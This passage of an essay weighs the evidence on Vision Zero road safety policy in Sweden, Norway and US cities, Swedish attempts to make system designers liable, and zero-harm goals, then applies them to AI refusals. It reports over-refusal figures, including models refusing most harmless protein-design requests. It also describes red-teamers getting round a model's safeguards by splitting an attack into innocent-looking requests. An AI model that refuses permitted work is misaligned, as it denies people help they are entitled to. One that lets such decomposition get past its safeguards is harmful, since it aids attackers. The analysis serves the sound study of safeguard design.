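The method assumes that both groups of places would have followed the same trend without cameras. This assumption could fail if the city tended to put cameras where there had just been a run of bad crashes, because crashes usually fall after such a run even without cameras. The results also cover only collisions and injuries, and the effect on deaths could be larger or smaller. Still, this is much stronger evidence than comparing the whole city before and after.

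Many Swedish drivers still speed despite the cameras. In 2022 about 54 per cent of traffic on national roads kept to the speed limit, up from 45 per cent in 2018, and average speed fell from just over 78 to just over 75 km/h over the same period. Hurtig and colleagues think better compliance with speed limits could reduce deaths the most. They also report that alcohol or drugs play a part in a quarter of road deaths, and recommend technical systems that stop intoxicated people from driving. So a quarter of a century after adopting the policy, Sweden had done much more to protect people from errors than to stop them from knowingly breaking the rules.

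### Norway's plans

Norway adopted Vision Zero in 2001 and has issued national action plans for road safety since 2002. Road deaths fell by about 6.7 per cent a year on average from 2002 to 2021, considerably faster than Sweden's long-run pace. Elvik and colleagues asked whether better plans were associated with larger falls in deaths and serious injuries.

The researchers scored five plans with a checklist. A plan earned points for features such as having a numerical target, analysing which problems cause most injuries, and making one organisation responsible for each measure. The scores rose from 19.9 for the first plan to 45.0 for the fifth. Plans with higher scores tended to coincide with larger falls, but the relationship was noisy, and the researchers say it cannot be read as causal. There were only six data points, the five plans and one earlier period. The researchers also acknowledge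 that the scores are rather arbitrary. In the fifth plan, 26 of the 45 points come from 13 safety indicators, each of which earns one point for covering a major risk and another for having a target.

The contents of the plans are less encouraging than the scores. The plans became more elaborate, but the share of measures that evaluations had shown to work fell from 14.7 per cent in the first plan to 5.1 per cent in the fifth. The effect of 87.5 per cent of the fifth plan's measures was unknown. Some of those may work well, since information campaigns and new training courses are hard to evaluate.

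Numerical targets did not clearly help either. Earlier research had found that countries with ambitious targets improved more. In Norway, deaths fell more than targeted only in the first three years after a target took effect, and the correlation between targeted and actual declines over the whole period was weak and slightly negative. This is weak evidence against targets, because Norway had none for the first eight years and deaths fell anyway.

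Norway's road deaths then rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, according to preliminary data in Moja Norwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026). The numbers are small enough that this 28 per cent increase could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, and each death were independent of the others, a gap at least this large would still appear about 9 per cent of the time. Several people often die in one crash, which makes such jumps a little more common. The rise is a reason to watch the next few years, but it does not yet show that the policy has stopped working. With a population of about 5.6 million, Norway still had only around 20 deaths per million people in 2025.

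### Pledges in American cities

The American record looks much worse. By early 2020, at least 68 cities had pledged to eliminate traffic deaths, usually within 5 to 15 years. *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* examines 18 that made the pledge between 2012 and 2016, using federal records of fatal crashes from 2007 to 2019. Total deaths fell significantly in only two, and pedestrian deaths in only one. Cities where many people walk, cycle or use public transport did best, as did those whose plans focused on walking and cycling. The study measured this focus by counting words in the plans, which is weak evidence of what the cities built.

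"Significantly" here means by more than chance would easily explain, which is hard to show when the numbers are small. For example, if a city has 30 fatal crashes a year and is observed for eight years before its pledge and four years after, its fatal crashes would have to fall by roughly a quarter to count as a significant change. Most of the cities could therefore have made modest progress that the study had no good chance of detecting. But with 18 cities and the usual threshold, about one would show a significant change in either direction by luck, so the two successes are not strong evidence of progress.

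In December 2025 the *Washington Post* published a widely noticed analysis of 27 cities. The blog post *The auto industry vs people's lives, chapter 915* (Braverman, 2025) quotes the finding, which is about pedestrian death rates in cities that had at least five pedestrian deaths a year before adopting Vision Zero. *Traffic Deaths Are Preventable* (pmarquez) describes it in the same way. *Monday's Headlines* (Aued, 2025) summarised it slightly inaccurately, as showing that traffic deaths had stayed the same or risen in all but one of the 27 cities.

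The distinction between all traffic deaths and pedestrian deaths matters because the two can change at quite different rates. Los Angeles launched its programme in 2015. Between that year and 2024, all traffic deaths in the city rose 26 per cent, from 240 to 303, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, while pedestrian deaths rose 63 per cent, from 97 to 158. *Are We Growing Numb to Record-High Pedestrian Deaths?* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that 290 people died in 2025, the year in which the city had planned to reach zero traffic deaths.

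Pedestrian deaths also rose across the country, by 70 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and although they have fallen since, drivers still killed 6,732 pedestrians in 2025, according to GHSA's *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026). A city that kept its pedestrian death rate steady while deaths were rising nationally may have done better than cities without a pledge. The *Post*'s comparison therefore shows that the cities failed to reach their goal, or even to move towards it, but not that their programmes had no effect.

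More recent city figures are mixed. Axios' *Traffic deaths surge in Denver* (2026) reports 93 deaths in Denver in 2025, 13 more than the year before and the most since 2013, although serious-injury crashes fell from 410 to 356. The City of Portland, Oregon, reports that deaths there fell for a second year, to 39. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) gives a federal estimate of 36,640 US road deaths in 2025, about 7 per cent fewer than in 2024. That is still over 100 deaths per million inhabitants, five times Sweden's rate.

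New York has one of the better records among large cities. After announcing its Vision Zero goals in 2014, the city lowered its default speed limit to 25 miles per hour and began installing cameras. Total deaths fell from 249 in fiscal year 2015 to 211 in 2017, according to New York City's *PMMR FY19 Vision Zero Section*, but climbed again during the pandemic. Pedestrian deaths averaged 111 a year after the announcement, compared with 141 before it, while the national number was rising steeply. Together with the camera study, this drop in pedestrian deaths makes it fairly likely that New York's measures saved lives, though the city is still very far from zero deaths.

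### Did the cities build anything?

Supporters reply that most American cities never really tried Vision Zero. Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities are Investing, Vision Zero is Working* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that investing in safer streets works, citing Orlando, where deaths fell by nearly 40 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The *Post*'s reporters largely agreed with the supporters, having found hostile motorists, lukewarm local leaders and little spending on pedestrians.

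The details from Los Angeles support the reply. A city audit blamed the rise in deaths on too little political support and departments that did not work together. When the city removed traffic lanes at Vista Del Mar, drivers protested, sued and tried to recall elected officials, and the city put the lanes back. State law tied speed limits to how fast people already drove and kept speed cameras off the streets until a recent trial. Federal money was also scarce at first. pmarquez notes that the national programme began with only $1 million a year, although Congress later provided about $1 billion a year for safer streets.

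Money does not guarantee useful construction, however. Chuck Marohn, an American critic of conventional road planning whom Braverman quotes, argues that cities learned to design projects to meet the conditions of federal grants. Some of these projects widened pavements and added bicycle lanes where this made little difference, while cheaper and quicker improvements elsewhere had to wait.

The success stories also need caution. Orlando is on the list because its deaths fell, but among dozens of cities, some will have a few good years by chance. Hoboken, New Jersey, removed parking spaces that hid pedestrians from drivers and has gone eight years without a traffic death, but it is small and compact, with little fast traffic. Supporters point out that more than 900 European cities have had at least one year without a road death, but many of these must be small. A town that averages one death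 a year will have none in more than a third of years, whatever its policy. Oslo is a better example. It has about 680,000 people and had only one traffic death in 2019, which would not have happened unless its streets were very safe.

If Vision Zero works only where a city pays for crossings and cameras, that would explain the American failures. But it would also weaken the case for the goal itself, because the crossings and cameras may be what made the roads safer. Supporters would need to show that adopting the goal makes cities more likely to build them.

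### The goal or the measures?

That link is plausible in Sweden. A road agency that judges itself by deaths has a reason to put a barrier on a dangerous road even if the barrier doesn't improve travel times, and the speed limits and cameras came after the goal. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Effects of Vision Zero* credits the policy with greater cooperation and with a system for measuring things like speeds and safe junctions every year against targets. It is reasonable to think this helped. But the agency doesn't estimate how many lives the policy saved, and there was evidence that roundabouts prevent deaths before anyone in Sweden proposed a goal of zero.

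Sweden has also not improved its roads at a steady rate, despite the goal. In 2021 and 2022 it did not adjust any speed limits to match the safety of its roads, and it put up median barriers on only 140 km of road. A review of speed limits that was due to finish in 2025 will now take until 2030 and will give more weight to mobility, which Vision Zero was supposed to rank below life and health.

To test the goal properly, researchers would need to compare places that adopted it with similar places that did not, and see which introduced more of the measures known to work. None of the Swedish, Norwegian or American evaluations does this. There is strong evidence that particular changes to roads and vehicles prevent deaths or dangerous behaviour, but only weak evidence that adopting the goal does. The goal may matter a great deal in a country where a capable agency takes it seriously, and hardly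 at all where a mayor signs a pledge and the streets stay the same.

Road safety gives good reason to look for AI equivalents of the cable barrier, a specific change with a measured effect on harm. It gives much less reason to expect results from a developer's promise that nobody will come to serious harm. Los Angeles made a similar promise in 2015. In Sweden, too, the designers' responsibility was a political commitment without a general legal duty behind it, so progress depended on whether each road authority and carmaker chose to act.

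## Did Sweden make system designers legally liable?

For the most part, Sweden did not make system designers legally liable. It gave the bodies that run its main roads a statutory duty to prevent serious injuries, but it never created a general duty for all system designers. The Swedish word *ansvar* can mean either responsibility or liability, and English accounts often use "liability" for what was a proposed duty to make roads safer. Belin and Tillgren do so in their study of the official documents from 1997 to 2009. Belin also knew the process firsthand, as secretary to the first inquiry.

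### The first proposal

When the government proposed Vision Zero, it promised an inquiry into what the designers' new responsibility should mean in law. It came under pressure to keep that promise in 1998, after a crash killed two men. Brittmarie Utterström, who led a voluntary organisation, the National Society for Road Safety, accused the Swedish Road Administration of causing their deaths, and the newspaper *Expressen* ran a series of critical articles. The government responded in 1999 with an eleven-point programme that included the inquiry. It also announced an evaluation of how Utterström's organisation used its government funding, which Belin and Tillgren interpret as a hint that the organisation should not criticise its funder.

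The inquiry, Trafikansvarsutredningen, reported in April 2000. It found many laws about roads and vehicles, but they mostly governed administrative procedures such as planning a road or registering a car. It concluded that responsibility for safety "hangs in the air". In rail, aviation, shipping and the workplace, the law specified in much more detail who had to do what. Carmakers already had some duties under product safety law, which required companies to remove dangers before selling a product and to act if a dangerous one had reached the market.

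The inquiry drafted a statute for everyone who affects road safety professionally. Its main duties were these:

- Designers would be responsible for the safety of the road system and would have to fit it to people's mental and physical limits.
- A designer whose act or omission put people at risk of death or serious injury would have to correct the fault, as far as this was economically and technically reasonable.
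- Every designer would have to plan, monitor and improve the safety of its own work.
- If no public investigation of a fatal crash took place, a designer would have to make sure that someone investigated it.

If a haulage firm had set delivery times that its drivers could meet only by speeding, the draft would probably have required the firm to change those times, whatever happened to the drivers in court.

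The inquiry proposed an inspectorate of 20 to 30 people, which would have been able to review designers' work and demand information, but not to order changes, impose fines or ban anything. The inquiry's first reason was that the duty was new, so nobody knew how well designers would fulfil it without compulsion. Its second was that an inspectorate that could order changes would arguably become a system designer itself. The second reason is weak, because the inquiry's definition of a system designer already included those who supervise road traffic.

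The inquiry's summary of its proposals mentions no new right to compensation for victims. So even the broadest Swedish proposal would have required designers to fix dangers without making them liable for the resulting harm.

### From all designers to the main roads

The government did not go ahead with the statute, but it kept the idea of an inspectorate and appointed a second inquiry to work out the details. Its report, *En vägtrafikinspektion* (SOU series, 2002), acknowledged that the designers' responsibility for safety often had no basis in law. A Road Traffic Inspectorate opened in 2003 as a unit inside the Road Administration. It had no formal legal basis for its work and relied on analysis and dialogue, though it did criticise its parent agency for lacking a safety culture. It closed in 2009, when a new Transport Agency took over.

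Parliament had meanwhile forced the government to appoint a third inquiry, which found that responsibility still lay almost entirely with individual road users. The inquiry considered a duty for all designers desirable but impossible to introduce all at once, so it suggested starting with the state's roads and adding other designers later. In 2008 a fourth inquiry proposed including all roads and streets, which would have brought in the municipalities, but neither proposal became law.

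Four Swedish inquiries had not led to legislation, but in November 2008 the European Union adopted a directive on safety management for the trans-European road network, the main routes that connect its member states. Sweden had opposed the directive, but the Transport Agency saw an opportunity and proposed a duty for every road authority in the country, whether state, municipal or private. Most of the organisations that commented on the scope wanted it to go beyond the EU minimum. The Road Administration, which managed more roads than anyone else, objected that the cost estimates were too vague. The government agreed and was also reluctant to add to the regulatory burden, so the Road Safety Act of 2010 covered only the roads that the directive required.

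The Act required road authorities to take, "systematically and continuously", the measures necessary to prevent serious injuries, and to deal with immediate risks first. Belin and Tillgren quote this duty but not the limit that follows it, which was that a road authority had to act only as far as was reasonable given a measure's benefits compared with its costs. Tingvall meant his answer of "Zero!" to rule out trading lives against money, but the one statute that put the principle into law allowed that trade.

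### What has changed since 2010

A second EU directive led Sweden to widen the Act from 1 February 2022. The amended text in Svensk författningssamling (2021), the official statute series, adds the national trunk roads, all motorways and some roads built with EU money. *Ändringar i vägsäkerhetslagen* (Regeringen, 2021), the government's bill to parliament, explains the changes. Before the amendment, the duty applied to the national transport administration and the company that runs the bridge to Denmark. Adding all motorways extended the duty to a few municipalities, for about 30 kilometres of road in total.

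The trunk roads added about 1,600 kilometres to the Act's coverage, for a total of roughly 8,000. The covered roads are among the state's busiest but make up only about 8 per cent of the length of its network. Road deaths in 2025 were most common where the limit was 70 or 80 km/h, so many of the dangerous roads are probably outside the Act.

Road authorities must now also rate the safety of every stretch at least once every five years, and the requirement to report on each fatal crash extends to the added roads. The limit on the duty now refers to whether a measure's benefits outweigh its costs, which is close to Learned Hand's test for negligence.

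The Transport Agency asked for an investigation into widening the Act beyond the EU minimum. The government accepted that a wider Act would probably make roads safer, but declined to propose one without a full analysis of the costs, which would have delayed the bill. In 2010 it had said it would monitor how the Act worked, partly to learn what an extension would cost, but it still did not know the cost in 2021.

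### Why the reform stalled

One obstacle was the breadth of the term "system designer", which covered driving schools, hospitals and road authorities. It would have been hard to specify what each must do and to check that they had done it. It is similarly hard to say who designed an AI system. International law was another obstacle, because the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic also places almost all the responsibility on the road user.

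Belin and Tillgren explain the rest with a scheme by the American political scientist James Q. Wilson. Wilson sorted laws by whether people expect the costs and the benefits to fall on many or on a few. Those who expect to pay a lot have a strong reason to organise against a law, while people who each expect to gain a little seldom organise for it. Applied to the Swedish proposals, the scheme gives the following picture:

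| Who would have the duty | Who would benefit | Who would pay | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All system designers | All road users | Nearly every organisation | Possible with broad political agreement |
| Swedish road authorities only | All road users | A few public and private bodies | Very poor |
| Road authorities across the EU | All road users | Authorities in many countries, with no strong common lobby | Better |

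The later inquiries narrowed the duty to make it clearer and more manageable, but this also concentrated the burden on road authorities, who could organise against it. Wilson thought it would take almost a miracle to pass a law that burdens a group able to organise against it. The United States passed such a law on car safety in 1966, but Wilson believed success required a skilled campaigner who could use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. Utterström had played that part in 1998, but Belin and Tillgren saw nobody playing it by the end of the period they studied.

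The scheme fits the later failures better than the first. The 2000 proposal would have spread its costs widely, and every party had supported Vision Zero, yet the government dropped it. The breadth of the definition probably explains that decision better than the scheme does.

Every version was easier to oppose because its costs were unclear. Trafikansvarsutredningen had estimated that its proposals would cost 50 to 60 million kronor a year, with industry and some state agencies paying 10 to 20 million of that. The estimate covered the inspectorate, the designers' quality work and the crash investigations, but not the barriers and rebuilt junctions that a duty to correct faults could have required, which might have cost far more.

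### What Sweden used instead

In the doctoral thesis that contains the legislative study, *Public Road Safety Policy Change and Its Implementation* (2012), Belin notes that Sweden meanwhile used "less intrusive" instruments. Belin and Tillgren counted twelve government initiatives between 1997 and 2009 that tried to influence designers through information, evaluation or cooperation.

One was Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. The rating depends on how well a car protects adults, children and pedestrians, and on its safety devices, such as electronic stability control. A carmaker breaks no law by getting a poor rating, but its customers can see the result.

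The state also used its own purchasing power. From February 2009, government agencies could buy or lease only cars that met high environmental and safety standards, with alcohol interlocks wherever possible. The same rules applied when agencies paid for car travel. The rules bound one kind of system designer, the organisation that buys vehicles or transport. They passed partly because the government was already writing environmental rules for its cars and could add safety requirements.

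For problems that no single designer could solve, the Road Administration used OLA, a Swedish acronym for objective facts, solutions and action plans. The designers involved meet, examine the facts and discuss possible solutions. Each then says what it is able and willing to do. If lorries keep hitting cyclists at a junction, for example, the municipality might offer to move the cycle lane and a haulage firm to change its route. Nobody has to admit fault, but offering nothing becomes awkward when everyone else has offered something.

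A reduced form of crash investigation survived in the Road Safety Act, which requires reports after fatal crashes. The transport administration also publishes yearly indicators, such as how many drivers keep to the speed limit, so outsiders can see where progress has stopped. The government also paid for more speed cameras, gave grants to municipalities and greatly increased its spending on safety improvements to national roads. Governments could try several of these tools on AI developers without first settling who is liable.

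### Did the missing duty matter?

Belin and Tillgren call the legal outcome meagre but hesitate to call it a failure. If information, money and cooperation were already changing what designers did, the government had less reason to build a costly system of legal duties. This view has some support, because road deaths fell fastest between 2003 and 2010, before the Road Safety Act could have had much effect. But the recession explains some of that fall.

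Critics reply that a responsibility nobody can enforce is too weak. McAndrews argued in 2013 that ethical codes for designers depend on self-regulation and give outsiders no leverage. More than two years after Vision Zero took effect, Trafikansvarsutredningen reported that road deaths were tending to rise, so announcing the principle had not been enough to reduce them.

Workplace law imposes a stronger duty. In most countries, employers have far-reaching obligations to keep workers safe and can face legal sanctions if they neglect them. An employer must separate forklifts from staff if the trucks keep hitting people in a warehouse, but the Road Safety Act does not oblige a municipality to act when cars keep hitting people on an ordinary Swedish street. Trafikansvarsutredningen hoped that similar duties on the roads would halve deaths within ten years, as had happened at work, but it did not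 show that workplace law had caused that fall.

No one has compared similar designers with and without a legal duty, so it is unknown how many lives such a duty would have saved. The softer tools probably work best on designers who have another reason to act, such as a carmaker that wants a five-star safety rating or a national agency with a safety budget. They have much less effect on a municipality that would rather spend its money elsewhere, and for designers like that the critics have the better case.

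Both sides are arguing about how to make designers prevent future deaths, not about who should pay compensation for past ones. The "ultimate responsibility" in Vision Zero is a task responsibility, here the task of preventing deaths, and it is not a direct precedent for suing a designer. A family seeking compensation from a road authority after a fatal crash would have to base its claim on another law.

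## Is zero harm a sensible target?

The Swedish Road Safety Act requires road authorities to act only where the benefits of a measure outweigh its costs, so the law falls well short of requiring zero deaths. Critics of Vision Zero think its goal should also allow for some deaths. Their objections are directly relevant to AI, because a developer that promised zero harm could try to keep its promise by refusing every request that looked risky.

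### A goal for the system or a rule for its users

A target of zero deaths is different from zero tolerance of mistakes, though the two are easily confused. Designers who aim for zero deaths expect mistakes to continue and try to make them survivable. A roundabout serves this target even though drivers still dent their cars in it. Zero tolerance means punishing or blocking every mistake, whether or not it was likely to hurt anyone. An example is fining people for cycling without a bell, which probably saves no lives.

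Vision Zero's target of zero applies to deaths and serious injuries. Tingvall and Haworth wrote in 1999 that minor injuries and accidents without injury were "more or less outside the scope".

Some supporters have blurred the distinction. *Traffic without violence*, an early and enthusiastic account of the Swedish policy, calls for a "zero tolerance attitude" and treats even one injury as too many. Critics have blurred it too. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and two colleagues placed Vision Zero in a religious tradition in which hard work and better choices can rid the world of suffering. That describes the policy poorly, because Vision Zero assumes people will keep making bad choices, but it fits some of the workplace programmes that share the name.

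### What would zero cost?

In *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999), Elvik argued that eliminating road deaths could kill more people than it saved. Poorer people tend to die younger, so a country that makes itself poorer through inefficient spending should expect some extra deaths. Elvik estimated from Norwegian data that every 25 million to 317 million kroner of lost income leads to one extra death.

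Elvik then imagined a programme that would cut Norway's road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. If every 25 million kroner spent led to one death elsewhere, the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year while preventing 210 on the roads, a net increase of about 1,145.

This result depends heavily on using the lowest estimate of the loss that leads to one death, 25 million kroner. At that rate, 1,355 deaths imply that the programme costs the country about 34 billion kroner a year. At 317 million per death, the same loss would cause only about 107 deaths, and the programme would save about 100 lives a year on balance. It would break even at about 161 million, well inside Elvik's range. Elvik claimed only that nobody could rule out a net loss of life, and acknowledged that no study of income and mortality fully met the usual criteria for showing causation.

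Converting costs into deaths is also a problem because the cost of a safety measure is not the same as a loss to the whole economy. Money spent on barriers becomes income for the people who build them. Life expectancy also depends on how equally a country shares its income, which makes any fixed rate for converting money into deaths doubtful.

A simpler version of the criticism needs no such exchange rate. If a programme costs 34 billion kroner and prevents 210 deaths, each life saved costs about 161 million kroner. If hospitals could save lives for a tenth of that, the money should go to hospitals first.

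Defenders of Vision Zero reply that governments can set a goal before deciding what compromises to make. Governments usually set unemployment targets after deciding how much unemployment they must accept. They do not set an economically optimal level of manslaughter for the police to aim for, even though every police force has a limited budget and leaves some crimes unsolved. Vision Zero treats road deaths in the same way, so an authority that postpones a measure for lack of money is still expected to carry it out.

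This seems right, and the lack of a deadline makes it workable. Norway had 87 road deaths in 2024, slightly fewer than Elvik's programme would have left, but getting there took more than two decades, during which cars also became much safer. However, the reply gives no way to decide which deaths to prevent first. Authorities still have to compare what each measure costs and how many lives it would save, so this part of the criticism holds.

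Elvik also argued that anyone who wants to minimise deaths must accept a "survival lottery", in which people drawn at random give up their lives so that their organs can save others. This is much less convincing, because someone can want to end one kind of death without wanting to minimise all deaths by any means.

### Does an impossible goal discourage people?

Long criticised "zero harm" programmes in mining and construction in 2012, arguing that absolute goals prime workers for failure and make them cynical. Most of the 20 Swedish local politicians interviewed for a 2005 report considered Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few thought an impossible vision was meaningless, while others thought it was still the only morally acceptable goal.

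Research on motivation gives some support to both sides. People generally try harder when a goal is more difficult, provided they are committed to it and able to make progress, but a goal that is too far away can make them give up. In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) considers four objections to unattainable goals and cautiously defends such goals.

Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero - Is it irrational?*, assessed the policy against independently developed criteria for rational goals and concluded that it was not irrational. They argued that a goal need only be approachable, meaning that people can get closer to it. Political movements have pursued complete freedom and equality to good effect, though nobody expects to achieve either. The goal of zero road deaths easily meets this condition, given Sweden's long decline in road deaths.

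There is little evidence that Vision Zero has discouraged anyone in Sweden. But a target of zero is harder to defend when it has a deadline. Los Angeles promised zero traffic deaths by 2025, so even a large fall in deaths would have counted as failure. An interim target like Sweden's gives people a goal they can reach.

### Hidden injuries and hidden conflicts

More practically, Dekker worries that people will manipulate the numbers. Managers who lose a bonus when somebody gets hurt have a reason not to report the injury, and workers may keep quiet because they expect blame. Recorded accidents then fall while the workplace remains just as dangerous, and the company loses the information it needs to prevent the next accident.

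This objection is strong against zero-accident bonuses but weaker against a goal of zero road deaths, which are hard to hide from the police and hospitals. Serious injuries are easier to miss even when nobody is cheating, as the Swedish police figures for cyclists show. A goal of zero therefore works best when someone other than the responsible organisation counts the harms.

Vision Zero's vagueness is a different problem. Langeland studied Norwegian policy documents in 2009 and found that keeping the vision abstract let everyone avoid its conflicts with other goals. Politicians could all vote for zero deaths and leave officials to decide whether a particular road should have a lower speed limit. Elvebakk and Steiro interviewed people working on road safety in Norway and found that they were relatively free to interpret the vision in their own way.

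Rosencrantz and his colleagues' work helps to show where Vision Zero is vague. Its direction (fewer deaths and serious injuries) and its end point (none) are clear, but it gives no date. Interim targets can supply one, but they do not settle who must do what. Värnild, Johansson and Tillgren note in *National Road Safety Policy in Sweden* that the target is not broken down for individual authorities. This criticism still holds, and Sweden's failed attempts to legislate for system designers are good evidence for it.

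### Who pays for enforcement?

The most serious moral criticism comes from Lee, who studied delivery workers in New York and argued in 2018 that the city's police used Vision Zero to target immigrants on electric bicycles, although these bicycles caused few injuries. In 2017 the police confiscated more than 900 of them and issued nearly 1,800 criminal court summonses. A worker who missed the court date could be arrested.

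Conner made a related argument in 2016 about "broken taillight policing", in which officers stop people for trivial offences in the hope of preventing serious ones. Conner argued that these stops fell disproportionately on Black neighbourhoods and took resources away from stopping dangerous driving. When officials in Portland, Oregon, consulted community groups, the groups opposed higher fines, mainly because they feared racial profiling.

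The Swedish policy never called for this, since minor offences lie outside its scope, and the usual reply is that the cities implemented it badly. That is true, but it doesn't excuse the cities. Under Vision Zero, designers are supposed to anticipate how people will behave, and that should include the police. A city that gives officers a new reason to stop people should expect them to use it as they have used earlier reasons. The criticism therefore still applies wherever the goal of zero deaths leads to zero-tolerance policing.

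### Refusing too much

For an AI model, zero tolerance would most obviously mean refusing anything that might be dangerous, but harmless requests often look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a program that runs in the programming language Python. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones, a problem researchers call *over-refusal*.

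Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with its Claude Fable 5.1 model, measures both kinds of mistake. Anthropic tested its models in seven languages with clearly harmful requests and with harmless ones on sensitive subjects. It ran the tests with and without the standing instructions that the model receives on Anthropic's website.

| Model | Standing instructions? | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused |
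|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | No | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | No | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5 | Yes | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | No | 3.33% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0.80% | 1.54% |

The instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Still, with the instructions, Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures, so developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict about what counted as help, and the tests left out the separate filters the company runs alongside its models.

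Over-refusal can be far higher in specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about protein design. The requests came in groups of three that described the same task for different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one that was a toxin or came from an organism under special controls. Individual models refused between 0 and 91.5 per cent of the harmless requests.

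Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent of the harmless requests, up from 33.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused all of the most dangerous requests, so the newer model could not improve on that group. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0 per cent of the harmless requests and 81.7 per cent of the most dangerous ones. Even the most dangerous requests had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them is not clearly better. On 15 further prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, all three models refused every time.

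So Opus 4.7's extra refusals had no benefit that this test could detect. They might still help against people who disguise what they want, which the test did not cover.

Refusals may also affect some people more than others, as traffic enforcement does. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports how often models refused harmless tasks after a prompt gave them a persona from a particular social group. One model in Google's Gemma 2 series refused about 13 per cent of the tasks about offensive language. Later Llama and Qwen models refused much less often than earlier ones, while newer Gemma models refused more often. If mentioning a social group is enough to trigger a refusal, people who describe themselves in their questions will probably be refused more often.

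### The price of one more catch

The numbers become difficult because malicious requests are rare. As an illustration, suppose that a model receives 100 million requests and that 1 in 100,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests. A developer can choose between two filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of honest requests blocked by mistake | 0.1% | 1% |
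| Malicious requests caught | 950 | 990 |
| Honest requests blocked | about 100,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Honest requests blocked per malicious one caught | about 105 | about 1,010 |

Filter A sounds very accurate, but more than 99 per cent of the requests it blocks are honest. In general, if a share *p* of requests is malicious, and the filter catches a share *c* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, the number of honest requests blocked for each malicious one caught is

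*f*(1 − *p*) / (*pc*).

The rarer malice is, the higher this number becomes, even if the filter itself stays the same.

Moving from filter A to filter B catches 40 more malicious requests and blocks about 900,000 more honest ones, or about 22,500 for each extra malicious request caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the malicious users want to do. If a wrongly blocked request costs an honest user €1 in lost time, each extra malicious request caught costs €22,500. That is too much to stop a scam that would take €1,000 from one victim. But if the malicious request had a one in a million chance of leading to a disaster costing €1 trillion, the expected loss would be €1 million, and moving to filter B would be well worth it.

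Blocking a harmful request also prevents less harm if the user can rephrase it or turn to another model. Even a very strict filter may not eliminate harm, because people can assemble something harmful from harmless pieces. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to make it reproduce known software attacks. The testers never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got a working one by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model to help. Anthropic would have to block a great deal of ordinary programming to prevent this by refusing requests.

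The consequences of false alarms matter as much as their frequency. When a filter stops a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, a less capable Claude model answers instead. An honest user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none, much as a driver who misjudges a roundabout gets a dented door rather than a serious injury. Because each false alarm does less harm, the developer can accept more of them.

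### Zero for which harms?

Vision Zero makes its goal manageable by limiting it to death and serious injury. A developer could likewise set a target of zero only for the gravest harms, and accept some risk that its model will write a cruel joke or help a student cheat.

Anthropic did something like this when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It set its cybersecurity filters to block even requests that were probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter filter that stopped the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged more coding requests that were harmless. In biology, it blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but feared that misuse could be catastrophic.

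*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a weaker model take over from Fable 5 on about 8 per cent of the firm's test tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In August Anthropic updated the biology filter, which reduced such handovers by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

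*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the release, defends the decision on the grounds that the realistic alternative to losing access to Fable about 5 per cent of the time was having no access at all. It also argues that Anthropic should cut the rate to 1 per cent and then 0.1 per cent, because most requests are not malicious. It seems reasonable to treat false alarms as a temporary problem that the developer must keep trying to reduce. The August update suggests that Anthropic could avoid much of the original blocking once it had time to improve the filter.

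A threshold that covers only catastrophes would be much narrower than Vision Zero, under which even one death is unacceptable. An AI model can contribute to a death by telling a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine or by responding badly to someone who is suicidal. Refusing to answer is often the wrong remedy in such cases. Someone in distress needs a careful answer and a way to reach other people, and ending the conversation may leave them worse off.

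Anthropic tested this with simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The Fable 5.1 model on its own behaved appropriately throughout 60 per cent of them, and the version on the company's website did so in 94 per cent. The samples were small, so the margins of error were wide, but instructions about how to respond clearly helped. A developer could aim for zero deaths like these without refusing to discuss suicide.

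Small harms should still count. Morgan, an Australian critic of Vision Zero, complained in 2018 that it neglects the combined harm of minor injuries. Slightly wrong answers given to millions of people can add up in the same way, and a developer should weigh that harm against the cost of fixing the model, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Measuring a disaster that has not happened

Road authorities can judge their progress by counting deaths because road deaths are common enough to count. This does not work for rare disasters. A nuclear power station may go years with few slips or welding injuries, but that record reveals very little about the risk of a meltdown. The British psychologist James Reason pointed out in 2000 that luck also plays a large part, so a dangerous organisation can go a long time without an accident.

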